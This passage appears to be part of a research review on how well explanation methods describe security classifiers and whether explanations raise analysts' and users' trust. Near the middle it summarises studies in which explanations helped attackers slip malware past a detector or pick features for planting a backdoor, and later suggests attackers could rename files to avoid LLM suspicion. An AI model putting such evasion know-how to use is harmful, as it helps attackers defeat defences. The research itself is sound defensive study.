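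Sparsity made a practical difference on long inputs. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled importance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to read, while LEMNA put 2,048 above that threshold.

The three methods that read the network had perfect overlap between runs because they repeat the same calculation each time. The methods that sample altered copies had an overlap below 0.5 on every system, and no more than 0.04 on DAMD. The small number of copies may explain much of this. LIME and LEMNA used 500 per input, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions.

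Run times ranged from under two microseconds per PDF for LRP to more than 11 minutes per app for LEMNA on DAMD. LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app. The figures for the sampling methods don't include the time to create and classify the altered copies, so those methods would be even slower in practice.

People outside the company that runs a classifier usually can't inspect its internals. For such cases, Warnecke and colleagues suggest using LIME, or training a copy of the classifier on its predictions and explaining the copy. They tested the second approach with LRP, and the copies made predictions similar to the originals'. Explanations of the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with explanations of the original on Drebin+, and about 55% on Mimicus+, so the copies apparently relied on partly different features.

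### How far to trust the accuracy scores

The accuracy scores come from deleting features, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to them. Warnecke and colleagues set app and PDF features to zero, and in DAMD's inputs they replaced instructions with one that does nothing. They compared the six methods with one another but not with random deletion, which He and colleagues later found could beat gradients and Integrated Gradients on a vulnerability detector.

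Other evidence only partly supports the recommendation. In the trend tests, Integrated Gradients did best on vulnerable code but was not among the leading methods for PDF malware. Bhusal and colleagues compared eight methods on their own models. Integrated Gradients had the highest average faithfulness score, 0.777, compared with 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP, but this score also relies on altered inputs.

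### Benign apps without explanations

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can identify which features matter only if the classifier gives some altered copies of an input a different verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% of the copies can be enough. Almost all malicious inputs reached that level, but most benign apps did not. The reported share of benign apps that reached it was between 24.2% and 32.6% for Drebin+ and at most 5.9% for DAMD.

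The cause is a bias towards benign verdicts, which He and colleagues also found. Only a few features make an app malicious, so deleting features rarely changes a benign verdict to a malicious one. For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros. Gradients attributed the verdict to the touchscreen, the launcher and permission to use the internet.

The row of zeros may be partly right. Suppose the phishing classifier passes an email whose only feature is a new sender. Removing that feature can't change the verdict, because the email passes due to the features it lacks. An attribution over the features that are present can't show this. A counterfactual can show that the classifier would have flagged the email if it had contained a mismatched link. An analyst who suspects that the classifier has missed an attack would find this counterfactual more helpful than a list of zeros.

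### Attacks on explanations and with them

Warnecke and colleagues concluded that none of the six methods is robust, based on a review of published attacks that manipulate explanations rather than on their own measurements. Most of those attacks make imperceptible changes to an image. Such subtle changes are harder to make in security, where an app either requests a permission or does not, and a careless change to code can stop it from running. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) have since proposed measuring how much explanations of security classifiers change as an attack on the input gets stronger. Earlier stability tests used random or local changes.

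Nadeem and colleagues warn that a truthful explanation can help an attacker, a danger the six criteria leave out. In one study they cite, Integrated Gradients revealed a few bytes in a program's header that an attacker could change to get malware past a detector. In another, attackers used SHAP to choose which features to tamper with when planting a backdoor, and succeeded up to three times as often as with a simpler method. A more faithful explanation is likely to be more useful to an attacker, so a security team has to decide who may see the explanations as well as judge how good they are.

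### What the explanations exposed

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would, and found features unrelated to security in all four systems.

The PDF detector relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones, and attackers do use it, so this was a sensible cue. But an attacker could avoid triggering this cue by hiding the JavaScript or not using any. Other influential features, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes on the pages, had no plausible connection with malware.

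The explanations for Drebin+ were better for malicious verdicts than for benign ones. For malware, they highlighted permissions such as sending text messages, which fits a known family of malicious apps that secretly text premium numbers. The touchscreen, launcher and internet features that counted towards a benign verdict were common in both malicious and benign apps. DAMD also learned a relevant pattern. In every sample of the GoldDream family, LRP and Integrated Gradients marked the same sequence of instructions, which belongs to the part of the malware that intercepts text messages and calls.

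The explanations for VulDeePecker highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned quirks of its training data. They may be right, but even the best methods in the trend tests tracked a vulnerability detector only loosely, so the explanations may have highlighted some of this punctuation by mistake.

In another example, a program copies 100 characters into a space for 50, a classic buffer overflow. The system replaces the numbers with labels such as INT0 and INT1 before the network receives the code, so the network cannot determine which number is larger. An analyst who sees these labels highlighted will probably read too much into them and assume that the network compared the numbers.

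### Shortcuts in network traffic

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI/ML for Network Security* why network data encourage shortcuts. Real traffic contains private and commercially sensitive information, so companies rarely share it. Researchers instead use traffic that is synthetic, stripped of detail or recorded on small test networks. Labelling it takes expertise, so they can't use the inexpensive online workers who label photographs.

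Nadeem and colleagues examined a model trained on CTU-13, a public collection of network traffic in which the malicious traffic comes from virtual machines that researchers deliberately infected. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on malicious and benign traffic. SHAP showed that it relied strongly on the destination port, the source port and the connection's start time.

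The start time is useless outside the collection, because new traffic always has a new time. To confirm that the model used it, Nadeem and colleagues took a benign connection to which the model gave a 65% probability of being malicious and moved its start time four weeks earlier. The model then gave it a 94% probability of being benign. The operating system usually assigns the source port arbitrarily, but the infected machines had used only a small set of ports.

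Retraining without the start time and source port lowered the model's balanced accuracy to 74.4%. The accuracy of a small decision tree fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nadeem and colleagues call the lower scores an improvement, because the original ones would not have carried over to real traffic. Several fairly popular studies had also used the start time and source port.

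SHAP scored worst on the deletion test of Warnecke and colleagues, but it was good enough to find this fault because it only had to suggest features worth checking. The experiment with the start time supplied the proof. SHAP was less helpful on other questions. The model missed one malicious connection to port 3389, which people use to control a computer remotely and which attackers often target. According to SHAP, this port counted strongly towards a benign verdict. The researchers could not make sense of this until they looked at the training data and found that mostly benign machines had used the port.

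Jacobs and colleagues wanted to explain a whole model at once, since explanations of single outputs can miss a shortcut if nobody happens to look at the right cases. Their tool, Trustee, takes a model and its training data and builds a decision tree as a surrogate. It judges a tree by several criteria:

- Fidelity: how well the tree's outputs match the model's. For classifiers, the measure is an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as the correct answers.
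- Low complexity: experts must be able to read the main branches as rules.
- Stability: Trustee builds several candidate trees and keeps the one that agrees most often with the others.

The tool then produces a report on possible faults. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to published models whose code and data were public. They found models that took shortcuts, relied on accidental correlations, or failed on traffic unlike the training data.

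Fidelity and stability compare only outputs here, so a tree could score well on both while using the start time where the model uses the source port. A suspicious branch in the tree is therefore a lead, which analysts can check by changing that feature and rerunning the model. One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is unsound. But Jacobs and colleagues warn that finding no shortcuts doesn't show that the model is sound, because no known method can show that an arbitrary model has none.

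### What experts could do with the explanations

None of Warnecke and colleagues' six criteria involves a person. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 of them. Of these 75, 58% aimed to help the people who use a model. Only 14% of the reviewed work included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. In 17 cases, the researchers did not specify who the explanations were for.

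That omission matters because a developer checking for shortcuts can work with a ranking of 135 technical features, but an analyst with a queue of alerts may not have time to use one. One study in the survey reported that even a simple tool can take a full day to get used to.

Bhusal and colleagues interviewed four security experts about explanations in three applications. They rated the explanations for coherence with the experts' knowledge and for actionability.

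| Application | Coherence | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual events in system logs | Low | Low |
| PDF malware | Medium | Low to medium |
| Images altered to fool a classifier | Low | Low |

For the logs, the expert saw a sequence of ten events that a model had flagged, coloured by each of seven explanation methods. Gradients and two other methods gave the most weight to the first event, the routine receipt of a block of data. Others treated that event as evidence against the alarm. The expert was surprised that any method would rank it first and asked for each method's confidence, because there was otherwise no way to choose between them.

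The PDF expert saw the top ten features from eight methods and would use only the methods that ranked a particular image feature first. This judges plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers' view that Occlusion gave poor explanations has the same problem. Occlusion's top feature was the time zone in the file's creation date, which may be a real shortcut even though it seems an absurd sign of malware. Warnecke and colleagues had found the same feature among the influential ones in their own PDF detector, and it was present in 99.9% of the malicious files and 85.5% of the benign ones.

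The interviews show that the four experts could not act on the explanations as they stood. All four said that current methods can't give meaningful explanations for real tasks. The PDF expert asked for a sentence on why each feature mattered and examples of files where that feature had helped. Four people are too few to support general conclusions.

### Agreement with the facts of an attack

Recent studies still use much the same measures. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) compares methods on fidelity, sparsity, stability and speed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds complexity as a criterion. It leaves out completeness because the methods it compares define that term differently.

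Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it agrees with how the attack works. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) calls this correctness and reports that SHAP missed several features that matter to known attacks, while a logic-based method found them. This standard has the same weakness as overlap with human rationales. For the model that relied on start times, an explanation citing real attack behaviour would meet the standard but misrepresent the model.

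Language models that investigate attacks raise this problem in a new form, because they write their explanations in fluent prose. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on logs from 51 scenarios, some of them attacks and some ordinary activity. The models had to do four jobs:

- decide whether an alert was a real attack;
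- find changes that would let an attacker keep access to a computer;
- find attempts to move from one computer to another;
- find thefts of data.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The researchers knew what had happened in each attack because they had either staged the attack or matched it to published records. A language model turned these facts into a paragraph, and a second model rated how well the paragraph supported each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations were rated higher for naming the right behaviour and files, and lower for contradictions and irrelevant details. Average ratings were 3.79 for judging alerts, 4.64 for movement between computers, 4.42 for keeping access and 4.23 for theft.

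Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations by hand to check the judging model. The model's ratings were within one point of their agreed rating 93.3% of the time, but two ratings would often be this close by chance because most of the averages were between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.575 between the model and the researchers and 0.409 between the two researchers.

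These ratings measure correctness by comparing an explanation with what the attacker did. They don't measure faithfulness, because a model can describe an attack accurately after flagging it for some other reason. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes it more likely that the reasoning influenced the verdict, but the ratings don't test this. Correctness may be enough for an analyst who can check each claim against the log, but not for a team deciding whether to rely on the model for future attacks.

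The ratings also cover only the attacks that a model detected. GPT-5 got a perfect 5.00 for explaining movement between computers, but it detected only 2 of the 24 instances in the condensed version of the logs. False alarms received no rating, although they can make up most of what an analyst reads. On one set of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches.

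Anand and colleagues read the explanations for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both cited a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence of an attacker covering their tracks. The researchers checked that the details in the explanations matched the logs, but this doesn't establish that the names caused the verdicts. Changing the names and running the models again would test that directly, as moving the start time did for the traffic classifier. If the alarms stopped, the explanations would have been faithful on this point, and attackers could probably attract less suspicion by giving their files dull names.

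## Explanations and trust in security classifiers

Researchers often say that security teams hesitate to use learned classifiers because nobody can see the reasons for their decisions. If that is the main obstacle, better explanations should raise trust. *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports hour-long interviews with 18 practitioners about this. Seven were managers, and most of the others were analysts, engineers, developers or researchers.

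### What practitioners say

False alarms bothered the practitioners more than opacity did. Seventeen of the 18 named weaknesses in the accuracy of learned classifiers, and 13 said the tools were hard to use. One manager said customers annoyed by false alarms will throw a tool out immediately. Missed attacks mattered less, because every tool misses some and a team can run several tools together. But when the participants described how they choose a tool, ten mentioned accuracy and ten mentioned usability, which includes how easily people can understand the output.

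An analyst can trace an alert back to the hand-written rule that set it off, so such rules are supposed to be the readable alternative. Some participants still found rules hard to understand when they were complicated or somebody else had written them. One manager described analysts going to a rule's author to ask what it meant.

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, the classifier's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants thought each kind would help. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the classifier was right, and nine to understand the attack. Confidence helped only with checking the classifier. One participant said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous.

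Participants also wanted to know what to do next. They asked which addresses and ports to block, who was attacking and why, and how colleagues had handled similar alerts. Even a faithful feature attribution can't supply most of this information, because the classifier never computed it. One manager saw less need for such advice, since the team already had approved procedures for responding to attacks.

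Some participants had doubts about explanations, mainly about whether they would save analysts time or add to their work. Some also feared that a wrong explanation could mislead an analyst, for example into dismissing a real attack as a false alarm.

People can also distrust a tool because they misunderstand its output. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts use two detection tools during simulated attacks. Some distrusted or misused the tools because they misunderstood how the scores were calculated. One tool scored how unusual the network traffic was, not how dangerous it was. Its documentation explained the scores, but some analysts found the explanation hard to follow.

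Security leaders also connect explanations with trust. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers. They found that a tool's transparency affects how much these experts trust it, which in turn affects how far they would let it act alone.

### More trust and deserved trust

These interviews show that people expect explanations to affect their trust, but not whether that trust would be deserved. Trust is deserved to the extent that it is high when the classifier is right and low when the classifier is wrong. The table gives invented ratings of analysts' trust in each verdict, from 0 to 100, for a case where half of the verdicts are wrong.

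| What analysts see | Trust in right verdicts | Trust in wrong verdicts | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 60 | 50 | 55 | 10 |
| Verdict with a persuasive explanation | 75 | 65 | 70 | 10 |
| Verdict with an explanation that is easy to check | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |

The persuasive explanation raises trust by 15 points but leaves analysts no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The easily checked explanation lowers average trust but makes analysts far better at judging which verdicts to trust. The persuasive explanation would therefore score higher on a questionnaire that measures only how much people trust the tool.

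Scores for appropriate reliance draw the same distinction for behaviour, because they count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

A tool can also earn trust by being accurate. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which 438 students judged ten emails using warnings based on other users' reports. The warnings differed in how many reports there were, who had made them, how accurate the system was and whether it disclosed its accuracy. Accuracy had the most influence. Greater accuracy made the students follow the warnings more, catch more phishing and raise fewer false alarms. This fits what the practitioners said about false alarms.

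### Microsoft's trial of a phishing assistant

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how an AI system's output changes what professionals do. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the system. The agent sorts the suspicious emails that employees report to their security team. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails as malicious or not. Bono assigned them to three groups at random:

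- Control group (52 analysts): they saw the emails in random order and read nothing about AI.
- Reordered group (59 analysts): they saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, but did not know that an agent had chosen the order.
- Informed group (56 analysts): they saw the same order, along with the agent's verdict, a short written justification and a statement of the agent's accuracy. The statement said that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

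The emails came from a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees reported. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure that no justification obviously conflicted with its email.

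The agent judged 23 of each analyst's 25 emails correctly, four of them malicious and 19 harmless. Its other two verdicts were planted errors, one missed attack and one false alarm. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and a malicious email was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have agreed anyway.

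| Agent's verdict | Informed group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points (not significant) |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points (not significant) |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The last row shows the over-reliance that some practitioners feared. Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared (about 26 of 56 analysts), compared with 17% in the control group (about 9 of 52).

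Analysts in the treatment group were not significantly more likely to accept the agent's false alarms. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and Bono concludes that they did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This conclusion is reasonable, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase in accepted false alarms.

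The agent still helped on balance. At the percentages in the table, an analyst in either group would catch about 4.1 of the five malicious emails among their 25. An informed analyst would correctly clear about 16.8 of the 20 harmless emails, and a control analyst about 12.9. The informed analysts therefore raised fewer false alarms, but the attacks they missed were more often ones the agent had also missed.

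Their trust was partly deserved, because an analyst who has read that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts are correct has good reason to accept most of them. To catch the other 5%, the analyst needs explanations that look different when the verdict is wrong, but Bono had chosen justifications that did not. A real agent's mistaken justifications might be easier or harder to spot.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the informed group saw the verdict, the justification and the stated accuracy together. It also saw the emails in a different order from the control group. Comparing the informed group with the reordered group would remove the effect of order, but Bono's table of agreement rates does not include the reordered group. Isolating the justification's effect would require another group that saw everything the informed group saw except the justification.

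Bono's main result is a calculation that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. It assumes that analysts skip every email the agent clears and that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the 93 original emails. If the agent were less accurate and a fifth of the emails were malicious, the figure would be 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails and 17% from seeing the agent's output.

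Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with the agent's verdict on those emails. But control analysts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed. This result also supports having some analysts check a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict or reasons.

### Formats for analysts

In the trial, analysts either saw a justification or did not. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format, with a recommendation from an AI assistant for each alert. One counterfactual explanation was that an alert would have had lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals let people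 try other values.

| Format | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Trust and accuracy rose together across the four formats, as one would expect if the trust was deserved. However, Rajhans's measure of "trust calibration" is only a score on a trust questionnaire, and does not compare people's trust in right recommendations with their trust in wrong ones. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

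Participants changed their first decision after reading the explanation in 12% to 23% of cases, most often with the combined format. Rajhans calls these changes justified, but the count includes every change, even from a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any format raised trust above the level the recommendation alone would have produced.

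### Rules written by a language model

In another study, low trust was a reasonable response to poor output. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked ten experts to assess intrusion-detection rules a language model had written. The experts saw each rule beside a description of the network it was meant to protect, and for some rules they also rated the model's explanation.

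The experts accepted 37.5% of the rules. The four most experienced were harsher, rejecting 11 of 16. On average, the experts rated the explanations about 3 out of 5 for helping them understand the rules, even though the researchers had removed bad explanations beforehand. Their trust in the system to write and deploy rules by itself averaged 2.0 out of 5, while their agreement that a person should stay involved averaged 4.3.

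The experts doubted one rule because it monitored port 22 for a service that ran on port 2222. They doubted another because its message was about password guessing over SSH, a protocol for remote login, but its conditions matched file-sharing traffic. That message was in effect an unfaithful explanation, and the expert caught it by reading the rule. An analyst who receives such a message from a neural network has no readable rule to compare it with.

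Di Filippo and colleagues did not compare explanations, so their results don't establish whether better ones would have raised trust. Any extra trust would have been misplaced for most of these rules. The experts gave somewhat higher ratings to tools for checking a rule, such as one that tests it (3.6) and one that finds examples of the attack (3.7).

### A quiz about an intrusion detector

In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured understanding instead of trust. They trained a decision tree, at most four levels deep, to classify network connections as threats or benign. One set of explanations used a fixed template to list each test on the connection's path through the tree. For the other set, they gave the language model GPT-4 the tree and the path, and it described the decision in simple terms, with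 background knowledge about the features.

Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, then took a quiz on whether the verdict would stay the same if one feature had a different value. Evaluators averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations, 39.5% higher than the average of 12.4 with the template. They also rated GPT-4's explanations as high quality more often (52% against 30%).

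The quiz tests simulatability. The template repeats the tree's own tests, so the template's low score is probably not due to a lack of faithfulness. As with the eight-feature model of apartment prices, people can have an accurate account of a model and still be unable to use it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only ten evaluators and their scores varied widely. There was also no group without explanations. Guessing true or false at random would give an average score of 12.5, so people may have learned almost nothing from the template.

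Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) point out in *eX-NIDS* that Ziems and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's explanations were accurate. Houssel and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the record of a connection that a detector had flagged and asked why it was malicious. Llama 3 called source port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely pick such ports for ordinary connections. An analyst who doesn't know this could find the explanation convincing.

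Houssel and colleagues reduced such errors by adding definitions of the features and information about the addresses to the prompt, which improved performance by over 20%. But neither language model had access to the detector's internal workings, and the scores measured only correctness and consistency with the record, so they could not show whether the detector had used the reasons given.

### Explained phishing warnings for ordinary users

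Most people encounter security classifiers through warnings on emails or websites. The largest test of explained warnings, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months while the company sent them simulated phishing emails. Some employees saw no warning, some saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and some saw a longer one that listed reasons, such as a link that did not match its destination.

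Both warnings made employees much less likely to click or to take dangerous actions such as entering a password. The longer warning gave specific reasons that were easy to check, but it did not work significantly better than the short one.

The design may partly explain this. The company put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails, so the warnings were always right. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees might have learned to treat any warning as a sign of phishing. In that case, employees didn't need reasons. Reasons might matter more if some warnings were false alarms and employees had to decide which to believe. The longer warning also looked like the company's usual ones, so some employees may not have read the list.

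*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025) reports that explanations made phishing warnings more effective in an online experiment with 150 people. Half saw Google's standard warning about dangerous websites. The others saw warnings from PhishXplain, a tool that marks up to four suspicious elements on a picture of the website and explains each one. Everyone then judged other websites without warnings. People who had seen the explanations followed the warnings more often, recognised phishing websites better and reported more trust in the warnings. The improvement was largest among people who knew least about security.

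PhishXplain raised trust without explaining the classifier. A separate tool, such as Google's, first flags the website, often because its address is on a list of known threats. A small language model then searches the page for suspicious elements. The explanations were correct for 96% of the websites, but the elements they named may have played no part in the flag. This hardly matters to someone learning to recognise phishing, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know why the detector blocked a legitimate website.

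Different wordings of an explanation can affect different mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) tested warnings on 750 people. Experts wrote some of the explanations, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 wrote the others. Some explanations named suspicious features of the email, while others were counterfactuals, for example that the email would have counted as safe if the link's text had matched its destination.

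Explanations that named features worked better against real phishing, while counterfactuals made people less likely to reject genuine emails. People found Llama's explanations clearer than the experts', but they did not click on fewer phishing links after reading them. They tended to click on fewer after reading Claude's. Clarity ratings were therefore a poor guide to how well a warning protected people.

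All the participants saw some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what explanations add. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues that compared warnings with and without explanations. There, explanations reduced clicks when the warning appeared after people had opened the email.

Trust and safe behaviour can also go together. In *APOLLO* (2024), people rated four warnings written with the help of a language model. The warning with the lowest trust rating led 61.9% of people to choose the safest action, compared with 76.2% for each of the others. The warnings were correct, so people were right to believe them, but this result can't show whether they would also have believed a false one.

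### Whether better explanations raise trust

Whether better explanations raise trust depends on what "better" means. None of these experiments changed one criterion and kept everything else the same. The table shows what each experiment changed and the criterion closest to that change.

| Study | What differed | Closest criterion | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Verdict, justification, stated accuracy and order together | None | Reliance, accuracy |
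| Rajhans | Format | Simplicity | Trust, accuracy |
| Ziems and colleagues | Template or GPT-4's text | Simplicity | Simulatability |
| Lain and colleagues | Warning with or without reasons | None | Clicks |
| Saha Roy and colleagues | Standard or explained warning | None | Trust, accuracy |
| Cau and colleagues | Writer and style | Simplicity | Clicks, trust, clarity |

The results support only the claim that adding reasons or changing their format can raise the trust that people report. None of these experiments varied the criteria of Warnecke and colleagues, such as descriptive accuracy and stability, so they provide little evidence about those criteria.

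Faithfulness is unlikely to affect trust directly, since users can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful. In a study outside security by Palod and colleagues, students found explanations helpful even though the model that wrote them had not seen the original reasoning. A faithful explanation may also lower trust, and sometimes it should. After LIME showed that the husky classifier relied on snow, fewer students trusted it. An analyst who learns that a traffic classifier relies on the date of the connection should also trust it less.

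Better explanations should therefore bring people's trust in the classifier closer to what is warranted, whether that means more trust or less. Explanations often fail to do this, even in general experiments on reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, richer advice made people follow correct advice more often but didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

No experiment on security classifiers appears to have varied the faithfulness of the explanation while keeping the verdict fixed. Such an experiment could use the phishing classifier. Two groups of analysts would see the same emails, each with a mismatched link and a company logo, and the same "phishing" verdicts. One group would read the true explanation, that the link caused the flag, while the other would read a false but believable one, that the logo caused it.

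Both groups might report the same trust at first. The experimenter could then ask which phishing emails the classifier is likely to miss. Analysts who believe the logo matters would watch for emails without logos, but the classifier catches many of those. Analysts who know about the link would be more likely to watch for phishing emails without a mismatched link, and the classifier misses those unless they contain urgent wording.
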